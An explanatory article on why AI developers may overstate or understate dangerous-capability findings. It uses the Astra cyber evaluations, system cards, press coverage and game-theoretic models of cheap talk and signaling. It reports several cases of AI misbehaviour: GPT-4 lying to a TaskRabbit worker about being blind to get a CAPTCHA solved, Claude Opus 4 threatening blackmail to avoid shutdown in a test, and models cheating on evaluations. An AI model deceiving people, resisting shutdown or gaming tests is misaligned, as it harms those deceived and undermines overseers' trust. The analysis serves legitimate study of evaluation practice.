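# Incentives for AI developers to overstate dangerous capability findings

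## What a dangerous capability finding is and what it means to overstate one

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. A dangerous capability finding is a developer's statement that a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments, customers and rivals act on these statements, though most of them cannot repeat the tests because the developer controls the model. The developer also has a financial stake in how people interpret the result. Since 2019, critics have accused several companies of overstating their findings. To overstate a finding is to present it, by honest mistake or by lying, as stronger, more general or more certain than the evidence supports.

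### From the test to the headline

GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, makes a convenient example, because the company published something at almost every stage.

A dangerous capability finding starts with a test. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and in others experts set the model to work on a real target. Uplift studies measure how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than without it; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them among the priorities for work on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model must turn known software flaws into exploits, meaning working code that uses a flaw to gain access or control. Reporting only that score would have claimed more than the evidence supported, because the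 model might have already met the answers in training, a problem called contamination. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI's staff worried about this and built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra clearly beat the company's previous model on this set too, and in doing so used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have no fix because the software's maker doesn't know about them.

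A capability result depends as much on how hard the testers try as on the task. Elicitation is the effort they make, through tools, prompting and computing time, to bring out a model's full ability. It is legitimate because real attackers will make the same effort, but the result then applies to that set-up. OpenAI labelled its Astra scores as those of a version with special access for defensive security work, unlike the default product. Anthropic made the distinction clearer in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. According to the system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners. Results for Mythos 5 therefore do not show what an ordinary customer can do with Fable 5.

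The format of a test can also raise or lower a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks at a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had hidden a gain in a dangerous ability.

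Next, the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a capabilities report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and advises the company's leaders. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The expert work that OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The experts may well have had more evidence, but readers of the post have to trust that the findings from those two systems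 extend to "many".

Developers often say that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, rather than that a model has one. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers had likewise added safeguards after failing to rule out that their models could help novices develop biological weapons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests cannot rule out any given harmful ability. So "cannot rule out" may mean that a model is probably dangerous, or that nobody has a test good enough to show that it isn't.

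The results then go into a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI?* (2026) compares these cards to product labels, except that companies publish them voluntarily. Companies therefore have considerable choice about what to include. Reed and his co-authors checked the 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a published reporting standard. They found that none fully described elicitation or stated what evidence would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Such gaps can understate the danger as well as overstate it. Google's report made Gemini look less dangerous by leaving out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest.

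Few people read a system card, so most learn about a finding from the blog post, which has to both warn about the model and launch it as a product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, opens by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and gives the Critical rating in the next sentence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic credited them with the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any model it had released. Both statements may be accurate, but a security chief could read either one as describing a threat, while a buyer could read it as a recommendation.

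Finally, the press can overstate a finding. Several outlets covered the Astra announcement of August 7 from the same cautious statement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) kept the doubt in the headline. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) kept it only in the summary line. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) presented the threshold as already reached, though its summary kept "cannot rule out". On August 19, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also presented it as reached. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until September 1. The headlines that omitted the doubt matched the company's eventual judgement, but they were overstatements when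 they ran because nobody had yet published evidence for them.

### Whose overstatement is it?

In the Astra case, OpenAI's text included the hedge and headline writers removed it. In a famous story about GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, the overstatement came from OpenAI itself. According to its system card, the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an errand site, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), and pretended to be blind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a human researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, since the model could not. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI's card left out those interventions. Journalists and authors then repeated OpenAI's version.

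Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test is harder to classify. Researchers gave models a fictional company's emails, from which a model could learn that an employee meant to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. (Strictly, this concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but both kinds of claim reach the public in the same way.) According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the team had stated this prominently whenever it discussed the work, and that researchers should not necessarily be blamed for how others read it. Hubinger's point is partly fair, but Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, had also said that he wanted a demonstration "as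 shockingly harmful as possible". A developer that builds a demonstration to shock people can foresee the headlines, so it bears some responsibility for them even if the text includes a caveat.

### Four forms of overstatement

The examples in this part are invented unless a source is named.

A result is false if it describes something the model did not do. For example, a developer might report that its model broke into a simulated power company when the model had actually copied an answer file that the testers left on the machine. Models do take such shortcuts, and AISI warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that they can make a test overstate what a model can do.

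A selected result is real but unrepresentative. Suppose testers ask a model 200 times to write an exploit for hospital software, and it succeeds twice. The announcement describes one success in detail and leaves out the 198 failures. Two successes might still matter a great deal, since an attacker can also try 200 times, but the announcement overstates the finding by letting readers assume that the model usually succeeds. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to accompany any striking anecdote with how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

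Sometimes a developer overstates a sound result by applying it to conditions that the study didn't test. For example, students with access to a model might do better than students without it on a written exam about growing viruses. The company might then announce that its model helps amateurs make biological weapons, even though the study involved no laboratory work.

A developer can also overstate a finding by presenting an uncertain result as certain. For example, a safety team might report that its tests could not rule out that a model would help a poisoner, and a month later the chief executive might tell a conference that the model can help one.

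Developers can overstate a finding without acting in bad faith. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* says of AI companies' claims in general that measuring a model's performance is difficult, and that an exaggerated claim is not necessarily a deliberate deception. Summerfield's group draws a parallel with the 1970s, when researchers believed they had taught apes sign language, until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing his chimpanzee. The group suspects that AI safety researchers are prone to a similar error, because most of them are sincerely worried and so may read too much into alarming behaviour. Such worry can lead researchers to overstate a finding even when they have no financial reason to do so.

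### Truth, belief and benefit

Arguments about announcements of dangerous capabilities often conflate three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker benefits from making it. The blurb for SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), a briefing for journalists, asks in quick succession what evidence supports the warnings, whether they are all just marketing, and whether financial interests lie behind calls to slow down. Answering one of the three questions doesn't answer the other two. If a chief executive announces that the company's new model can break into bank payment systems, the claim may be true or false, the executive may or may not believe it, and the executive may or may not benefit from making it, in any combination.

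| True? | Believed? | Benefits? | An invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The tests were sound, and banks rush to buy the defensive version. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The tests were sound, and the company loses half a year of sales while it builds safeguards. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The executive thinks the tests were flawed but wants the publicity. Outside testers later confirm the ability. |
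| Yes | No | No | The executive doubts the tests but company policy demands an announcement. Investors take fright, and the ability proves real. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nobody noticed a scoring error, and the news brings in customers. |
| No | Yes | No | Nobody noticed a scoring error, and the company shelves a harmless model. |
| No | No | Yes | The executive knows of the error and uses the claim to win a government contract. |
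| No | No | No | The executive knows of the error and hopes for a contract, but the customers leave. |

Sincere precaution is a warning or restriction that the developer believes the evidence justifies, even if it is also profitable. Strategic alarm is a warning that someone makes or exaggerates to gain some benefit. The table cannot fully show this difference, because an executive may believe in a danger and still exaggerate it to get attention, and because the hoped-for benefit may never arrive. The engineers who ran a test, the lawyers who cleared the post and the executive who gave the interview may also believe different things.

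In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". The two were talking past each other. Coxon was describing what developers believe and Serazio how a warning can benefit them, so both can be right. Neither remark bears on whether the danger is real. Because Coxon had resigned, much of any commercial benefit from his warning would have gone to the company he was accusing of gambling with people's lives.

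Outsiders most want to know whether a claimed finding is true, but often they cannot tell when the claim appears. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes that the large developers work with models weeks before the public sees them. Outside testers get access to some models, as they did to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but until then outsiders have mainly the developer's word. Economists have formal models of this situation.

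### Reasons to raise the alarm and reasons to keep quiet

Critics mainly suspect that developers benefit from overstatement in three ways. The first is advertising, since customers may conclude that a model able to defeat the world's best-defended software must also be good at routine office work. The second is regulation. Alarm helps to justify licences and compulsory tests, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small rival. Critics call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the regulated companies instead of the public. The third is a respectable reason not to publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run. Keeping the model closed lets the company go on charging for access.

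The same finding can also burden the developer, though. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, this duty begins during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. With Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release, limited advanced security work at first to a small group of testers, and warned customers that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate tasks. It also monitored all of the model's tool use outside the company, at what OpenAI called "significant compute cost". A published finding could also expose the developer to liability, because it records that the developer knew of a danger before anyone was harmed.

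Developers also have motives to understate a finding, which means presenting a model as less dangerous than the evidence shows or a proper test would show. Only counting cases can establish how often each error happens, but understatement is easier to commit unnoticed, because a company can run a half-hearted test and accurately report the low score. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which critiques reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accuses all three of doing too little to elicit their models' capabilities and so underestimating them. It also accuses them of sharing too little for outsiders to judge by how much.

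## The economics of claims that outsiders cannot check

AI developers, like job applicants, salesmen and politicians, often know more than their audience and gain or lose depending on what it believes. Economists have developed theories of when a listener should believe such speakers, most of which assume that the speaker cares only about its own interests. These theories suggest that a self-interested AI developer will exaggerate if it benefits from alarm, if outsiders are unlikely to detect the exaggeration, and if backing up the claim takes little money or effort.

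### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that it can still convey some information when the speaker has something to gain, if the two sides' interests are fairly close. The speaker can credibly say roughly, but not exactly, how large something is, and can be more precise when the interests are closer.

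Let *t* be the true danger of an AI, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows *t*. The public chooses a level of alarm and wants it to equal *t*. The developer wants a somewhat higher level, *t* + *b*, because alarm increases its sales. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the level of alarm and its own target.

Suppose the true danger *t* lies between 0 and 1, and a developer wants public alarm to exceed it by *b* = 0.1. Exact figures soon become useless. A developer whose AI is at 0.5 reports 0.6, the public learns to subtract 0.1, the developer reports 0.7, and so on. But two vague words can still be informative. The developer says "mild" if *t* is below 0.3 and "severe" if it is above. Knowing this, the public responds to each word with the middle of its range, 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "severe". A developer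 exactly at 0.3 wants an alarm of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. Every other developer prefers the word that matches its side of the cut-off. In general the cut-off lies at 0.5 − 2*b*. When *b* reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and every developer says "severe", so the word no longer tells the public anything about the danger.

In this example, the public's estimate of 0.65 is right on average, because it equals the average danger of the AIs that developers call severe. But a developer whose AI has a danger of 0.95 gets the same reaction as one whose AI is at 0.35. Exaggeration therefore does the most harm to developers with grave findings and to anyone who needed to hear about them.

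Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*, a survey of this field, that cheap talk conveys nothing if every speaker wants the same response whatever the truth. For example, all job applicants want the highest wage, so they would all claim to be brilliant. Similarly, if all developers wanted to cause as much alarm as possible, listeners would have no reason to heed any of their warnings. Sobel also notes that talk can fail even when both sides want the same thing. If listeners ignore warnings, speakers have no reason to word them carefully, which gives listeners a reason to keep ignoring them.

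### Customers and regulators listening together

Developers seldom speak to only one audience, and a claim that attracts customers and investors may also provoke regulators and the public. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines when a second listener makes a speaker more honest.

In their set-up the truth takes one of two values, so let the AI be either dangerous or ordinary. For each audience, write down what the developer gains if that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. Call the gain *v* with customers and *w* with regulators. The developer will be honest with customers in private if *v* is zero or more in both cases, and with regulators in private if *w* is zero or more in both cases. In public one statement reaches everyone, so only the sum *v* + *w* has to be zero or more in both cases. Here is an example with invented figures:

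| The truth | Gain from honesty with customers (*v*) | Gain from honesty with regulators (*w*) | Gain from honesty in public (*v* + *w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is dangerous | +60 | −20 | +40 |
| The AI is ordinary | −30 | +50 | +20 |

A developer speaking only to customers would call an ordinary AI dangerous, because telling the truth would lower its payoff by 30. If it spoke only to regulators, it would call a dangerous AI ordinary, because the truth would lower its payoff by 20. When it speaks to both publicly, it does better by telling the truth in either case. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They suggest that it could arise for a firm that wants the best possible credit rating and the lowest possible wage demands. In private, the firm would overstate its finances to the rating agency and understate them to the union, but it can't do both when they hear the same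 claim.

When customers reward a claim and regulators punish it, the developer has a reason to be honest only if the size of the reward or punishment depends on whether the claim is true. Otherwise, the developer would simply make whichever claim paid more overall. In the table, both depend on the truth. Customers pay more for a true claim than a false one because they soon find out what the AI can do. Restrictions cost less when the AI is dangerous because the developer would have needed some of the safeguards anyway.

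Publicity doesn't keep a developer honest when both audiences reward alarming claims. Suppose regulators respond to a danger claim by hiring the developer for defensive work, or by adopting rules that hurt its rivals more. The developer might then lose 40, instead of gaining 50, by telling them that an ordinary AI is ordinary. The sum in the bottom row becomes −70, and the developer exaggerates in public as well as in private. The argument that publicity keeps developers honest therefore depends on how they expect officials to react.

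Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, extended the analysis to a continuous scale like the 0-to-1 scale of danger above. If both audiences matter equally, a speaker addressing them in public behaves as if it had one listener and its bias were the average of the two. Suppose a developer wants customers to be 0.5 more alarmed than the truth warrants and regulators 0.5 less alarmed. Neither should believe what it says in private, but its average bias is zero, so it can credibly tell the exact truth in public. If it wants both to be 0.5 more alarmed, it can't credibly tell either of them anything, in public or in private.

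A developer can also be less honest in public than in private. Suppose it wants customers 0.5 more alarmed but doesn't want to mislead regulators. It can tell regulators everything in private, but in public its bias averages 0.25, the point at which talk becomes uninformative. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and compare it to a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if the writer knows that the subject will read it. A developer's closed briefing to a security agency could likewise be franker than its blog post.

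Farrell and Gibbons proved that, in their simple model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest in public. That result can fail when the speaker has three possible types instead of two. In a 2008 thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean found such cases, where private talk was credible but public talk was not.

The general idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory and found that a second audience changed the communication between the speaker and the first. More information also got through in the games where honesty is possible in theory.

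### Claims that someone can check

The outcome changes if the speaker can prove what it says. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. More formally, a seller of quality *q* names a set *D* that contains *q*, and the buyer assumes the worst quality in *D*. The seller therefore does best to name *q* alone, which reveals the truth even if no law requires him to disclose it.

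When showing the evidence does no harm, a developer that profits from alarm should want to show someone a working exploit, and if it announces a terrifying ability but shows nothing, listeners should suspect that it has little to show. Many critics of AI companies reason this way, but some evidence is dangerous to publish. An exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed, or instructions for growing a virus, could do a great deal of harm. A sincere developer may therefore withhold its evidence and look the same as one that is bluffing, unless it can show the evidence confidentially to someone whom outsiders trust.

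The audience must also know what the developer is holding back. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result as Grossman for a salesman who chooses which facts to report. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders usually can't verify that statement when an AI company makes it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* facts. The seller then reports the *k* most favourable. Similarly, a developer that wants to cause alarm and has 40 test results, but room for only three in a press release, will pick the three most frightening. A careful reader can correct for this by assuming the other 37 were no more frightening than the mildest of the three, but only if the developer says there were 40 results.

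Some claims are too vague for anyone to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which a patient can't verify because nobody has defined "best". "The most dangerous AI ever built" is vague in the same way. If a developer instead says, "Our AI found a flaw in this version of this browser", the browser's maker can check.

It is also easier to prove that one has an ability than that one lacks it. Sobel points out that a pianist can show that she plays well but may be unable to show that she can't play better, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. The same asymmetry helps to explain why understatement is easier to hide than overstatement, at least where a developer can demonstrate the danger without causing it.

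Most announcements fall between cheap talk and proof, because developers can lie but have some reason not to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this situation, and its examples of such reasons include possible penalties, the effort of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying. In the model, almost every speaker exaggerates and listeners allow for it. If readers expect every developer to inflate its results by a fifth, they will read an honest score of 60 as 50, so even a developer that would rather tell the truth has a reason to inflate. Speakers stay close to the truth when lying is strongly deterred, but when almost nothing deters it, they crowd together at the top of the scale, which leaves no stronger claim for the worst case. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations for companies that are their firm's clients.

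### Signals that a bluffer cannot afford

A speaker who can't prove a claim can still promise to pay if it turns out to be false. In Grossman's discussion of warranties, a seller who can't prove that a car is sound can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers should be wary of a seller who refuses. A developer could similarly promise to pay a large sum to charity if independent testers failed to reproduce its finding.

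The promise is a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such signals succeed. Suppose half of all workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A course of *y* units costs the weaker workers *y* in money and effort, but the stronger ones only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has completed at least *c* units and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers stay away if 2 − *c* is less than 1, so *c* must be more than 1. Stronger workers enrol if 2 − *c*/2 is more than 1, so *c* must be less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if the course teaches nothing. If *c* were 0.8, everybody would enrol, and employers couldn't use the diploma to tell the groups apart.

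Expense alone doesn't make a signal convincing. If sincere and bluffing developers gain equally from being believed, a lavish safety conference doesn't help the audience tell them apart, because both can pay for it. Withholding the AI from sale can be more informative. A developer that really has a dangerous AI gives up less by withholding it than a bluffing developer does, since releasing it might have led to lawsuits or a disaster.

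### When a false alarm pays

In an invented example, a developer with an ordinary AI considers claiming that the AI is dangerous. The claim would bring in $100 million through publicity and influence, but if outsiders exposed it as false, the developer would lose $300 million through fines and lost trust. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected profit in millions of dollars is 100 − 300*p*, so lying is profitable on average when *p* is below one third.

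To be believed, though, the developer may have to act as if the danger were real.

| What the developer does | Expected profit from the lie | Pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the announcement only | 100 − 300*p* | 0.33 |
| Also spends 40 on safeguards | 60 − 300*p* | 0.20 |
| Also withholds the AI, losing 80 in sales | −20 − 300*p* | Never pays |
| Spends 40 on safeguards and withholds the AI when computing power is scarce, losing only 10 | 50 − 300*p* | 0.17 |

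In the last row, the developer couldn't have sold much access to the new AI, because serving customers takes computing power and its chips are already busy with older products. Withholding the AI looks like a sacrifice but costs the developer perhaps 10, so lying is profitable again. To judge how much withholding an AI proves, an outsider needs to know what the developer could have earned by selling access.

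The costs that deter a liar can also deter an honest developer. Suppose the AI really is dangerous, so there is no lie to expose. Announcing the danger, adding safeguards and withholding the AI still comes to 100 − 40 − 80, a loss of 20. A developer that cared only about money would keep quiet and sell the AI, unless silence was also expensive. If a silent release would lead to an expected 70 in lawsuits and repairs, the warning becomes the better choice by 50. The developer with the ordinary AI faces no such losses, so it still does better to say nothing. The difference of 70 makes the warning worthwhile only for the developer with the dangerous AI, just as a cheaper course makes education worthwhile only for Spence's stronger workers. Without liability for harm, making false alarms more expensive could also reduce the number of true ones.

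The wording of a claim also affects its expected profit. One failed demonstration could discredit "Our AI can break into any bank," but "We cannot rule out that our AI could break into a bank" is almost impossible to disprove. Suppose a developer loses 300 if a claim is exposed. If the bold version brings in 100 with a 0.3 chance of exposure, its expected profit is 10. The hedged version might bring in only 30, but with a 0.02 chance of exposure its expected profit is 24. A calculating developer would choose the hedge, but so would a careful scientist, so outsiders can infer little about motive from the phrase. OpenAI's pause in some internal work on Astra made its own "cannot rule out" statement more credible than the words alone, though outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause cost.

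### What the models leave out

The calculation assumes that a developer making a false claim knows the claim is false. A developer that has convinced itself of a false finding will expect outsiders to confirm it, so the risk of exposure won't deter it. It will also willingly pay for safeguards and accept lost sales. A costly signal is therefore good evidence of what a developer believes, but much weaker evidence of what its AI can do.

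People inside a company also have different motives, which can help outsiders. An engineer may want a good reputation among scientists, while the sales director wants customers. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that outsiders can learn the whole truth about a question with several dimensions when more than one informed speaker reports on it. This requires separate accounts, but a system card contains only one, approved by the company. Some employees may also refuse to exaggerate, however much they would gain. Sobel cites experiments in which some people were reluctant to lie even when it would have made them money.

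Reputation is the largest omission. Grossman assumes that buyer and seller will never deal again, Farrell and Gibbons set reputation aside, and Spence writes about people who enter the market too rarely to build one. AI developers make announcements repeatedly. Sobel warns that concern for reputation can make signals more or less informative, depending on the case. The 300 in the example could stand for a loss of 60 in credibility on each of the developer's next five announcements. If the developer expects to make only one more, it would lose 60 from exposure instead of 300, and would gain from the bare announcement even if exposure were certain. A company that is about to be sold, or that may run out of money within the year, has the most reason to risk its reputation like this.

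## How a danger warning advertises the model

A warning can help sell an AI model because the skills that make a model dangerous are often skills that customers will pay for. A model that finds unknown flaws in browsers could help a criminal break into computers, but it could also help a browser maker fix those flaws. Finding flaws also takes patient work on unfamiliar code, so a company that only wants its billing software rewritten may take the warning as a sign that the model can do the job. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the theory that AI companies raise alarm for profit, but he summarizes its logic as the claim that an AI smart enough to kill all humans "must be smart enough for your business workflow".

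### From the warning to the sale

The more often developers issue danger warnings for ordinary models, the less a buyer should infer from one. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models are outstanding, and that developers issue warnings for 60% of the outstanding models and 20% of the ordinary ones. Warnings would then accompany 18 outstanding models and 14 ordinary ones, so a buyer who hears a warning should raise the chance that the model is outstanding from 30% to about 56% (18 in 32). If developers issued warnings for 60% of the ordinary models too, the chance would stay at 30%. A warning therefore works as an advertisement only while developers issue warnings more often for outstanding models than for ordinary ones, and each false alarm makes the next warning less useful to the seller.

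The press then spreads the claim for free, because a frightening test result is news. Companies have to pay for ordinary advertisements, and readers discount them. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a British campaign against the AI industry, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeated AI researchers' estimates of a 10% to 30% chance of human extinction and seldom asked for evidence. Jones writes that other companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage.

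A danger warning reaches investors, engineers and governments as well as customers. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) focuses on investors, who may think a technology able to destroy humanity deserves a huge share of society's money. Engineers may want to work on the most important technology of their time, or to help make it safe. A government that fears attacks may buy the model for its own defence.

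Rivals also notice publicity about a new model. Before launching GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between AI companies. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the forecasters predicted that publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would slow the race. It adds that keeping quiet has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability.

### Disobedience is harder to sell than skill

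Some dangerous behaviour makes a poor selling point. For example, an outstanding model might be worth $1 million a year to a buyer. A warning that raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the model is outstanding from 30% to 56% would then add about $260,000 to its expected value. But if the warning is that the model sometimes ignores instructions, it might also raise the buyer's estimate of the chance of a $5 million accident from 1% to 8%. That adds $350,000 in expected costs, which outweighs the gain and makes the model less attractive to the buyer.

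Quanta Magazine argues that companies tell stories about AIs with wills of their own because they assume these make the technology look powerful, but that an AI that really cared about its own survival would be a worse product. It might save its energy or refuse a risky job, and it wouldn't willingly work all day for someone else. By October 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus thought misbehaving agents were already bad for business. Marcus (2026), *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, lists legal liability for such agents among the reasons to doubt the enormous valuations AI companies were seeking.

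Whether a finding of deception hurts sales depends partly on whom the model deceives. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model threatened an employee of the company it was supposed to work for, which no employer wants. GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker is less clearly bad for sales because the model told it to a stranger while carrying out its assigned task. A buyer could find that alarming or resourceful.

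### What happened in the TaskRabbit test

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources on its own. The system card describes the model messaging a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then gave it the solution.

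The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* gives a longer account, with a transcript. The testers wrote in the prompt that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs and wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening an account there meant solving a CAPTCHA, so they added, "Your task is to hire a human to make a 2Captcha account". The prompt also included a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with a balance of $250. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and sent back the text of each page, making allowances when a command was unclear.

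The model wrote the job advertisement itself and offered $20. The worker opened the account, but another CAPTCHA appeared when the model tried to log in. The model proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher then deleted the model's reasoning and replaced it with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model asked the worker for help, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker asked about robots only after the site presented yet another CAPTCHA.

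The model came up with the reply about its eyesight itself. Nothing in the published transcript tells it to lie, although the false name encouraged it to pose as a person and the testers have withheld the exact opening prompt. The worker then solved the last puzzle, and the model left a five-star rating and a 10% tip, but the puzzle had expired by the time it returned to 2Captcha. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again and ended the test, so the model never got into the account.

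The card's five lines are accurate but omit the prompt, the hint and the failure. A reader would naturally assume that the idea of hiring someone came from the model and that the model succeeded. It is also unclear how much the lie achieved, since the worker had already solved one CAPTCHA before asking the question. The testers helped with obstacles that seemed trivial because they were looking for abilities just beyond those of the models of the day. This is a sensible way to anticipate what later models might do, provided that readers know about the help.

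OpenAI also published findings that a company trying to frighten people would have had reason to omit. Directly after the anecdote, the card reports that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating on their own, and elsewhere it says that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits. But the anecdote was much easier to remember than those results. The Independent's *‘No, I’m not a robot’* said in launch week that the model "tricks worker into thinking it is human". In the Vice article *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, Cox took the card's last line as a summary of the result. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, later filed the test as Incident 498, titled *GPT-4 Reportedly Posed as Blind Person to Convince Human to Complete CAPTCHA*.

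In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on the American talk show *Morning Joe*. In his version, OpenAI gave the model CAPTCHAs to solve, and when the model failed, it went to a website where people hire workers. He concluded that AI could already invent things and manipulate people, and a host called the example terrifying. Harari also told the story on *The Daily Show* and in the New York Times, according to Quanta Magazine.

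Critics of the story have made mistakes too. Quanta Magazine corrected its description of how humans guided the model, but the corrected article still says at one point that OpenAI's researchers gave the instructions, when the Alignment Research Center ran the test. The article also plays down the lie, arguing that the excuse was statistically likely because the training data contained many accounts of blind people struggling with CAPTCHAs. The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses a similar idea in her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, which likens AI systems to mirrors that reflect human thought without thinking. The training data may explain where the excuse came from, but the model still gave a stranger false information to get a job done. A fraudster could use that ability whether or not the model has anything like an intention.

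### The critics' case

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, introduces it as a kind of technological doom-mongering. Vinsel's original targets were mainly academics and journalists who took a company's inflated claims at face value and changed only the conclusion, from wonderful to terrible. Harari's story fits that definition, though he had nothing to sell for OpenAI. Writers such as Jones now use the word for companies that criticise themselves to look powerful. That is an accusation about the companies' motives, whereas Vinsel's definition requires only credulous critics.

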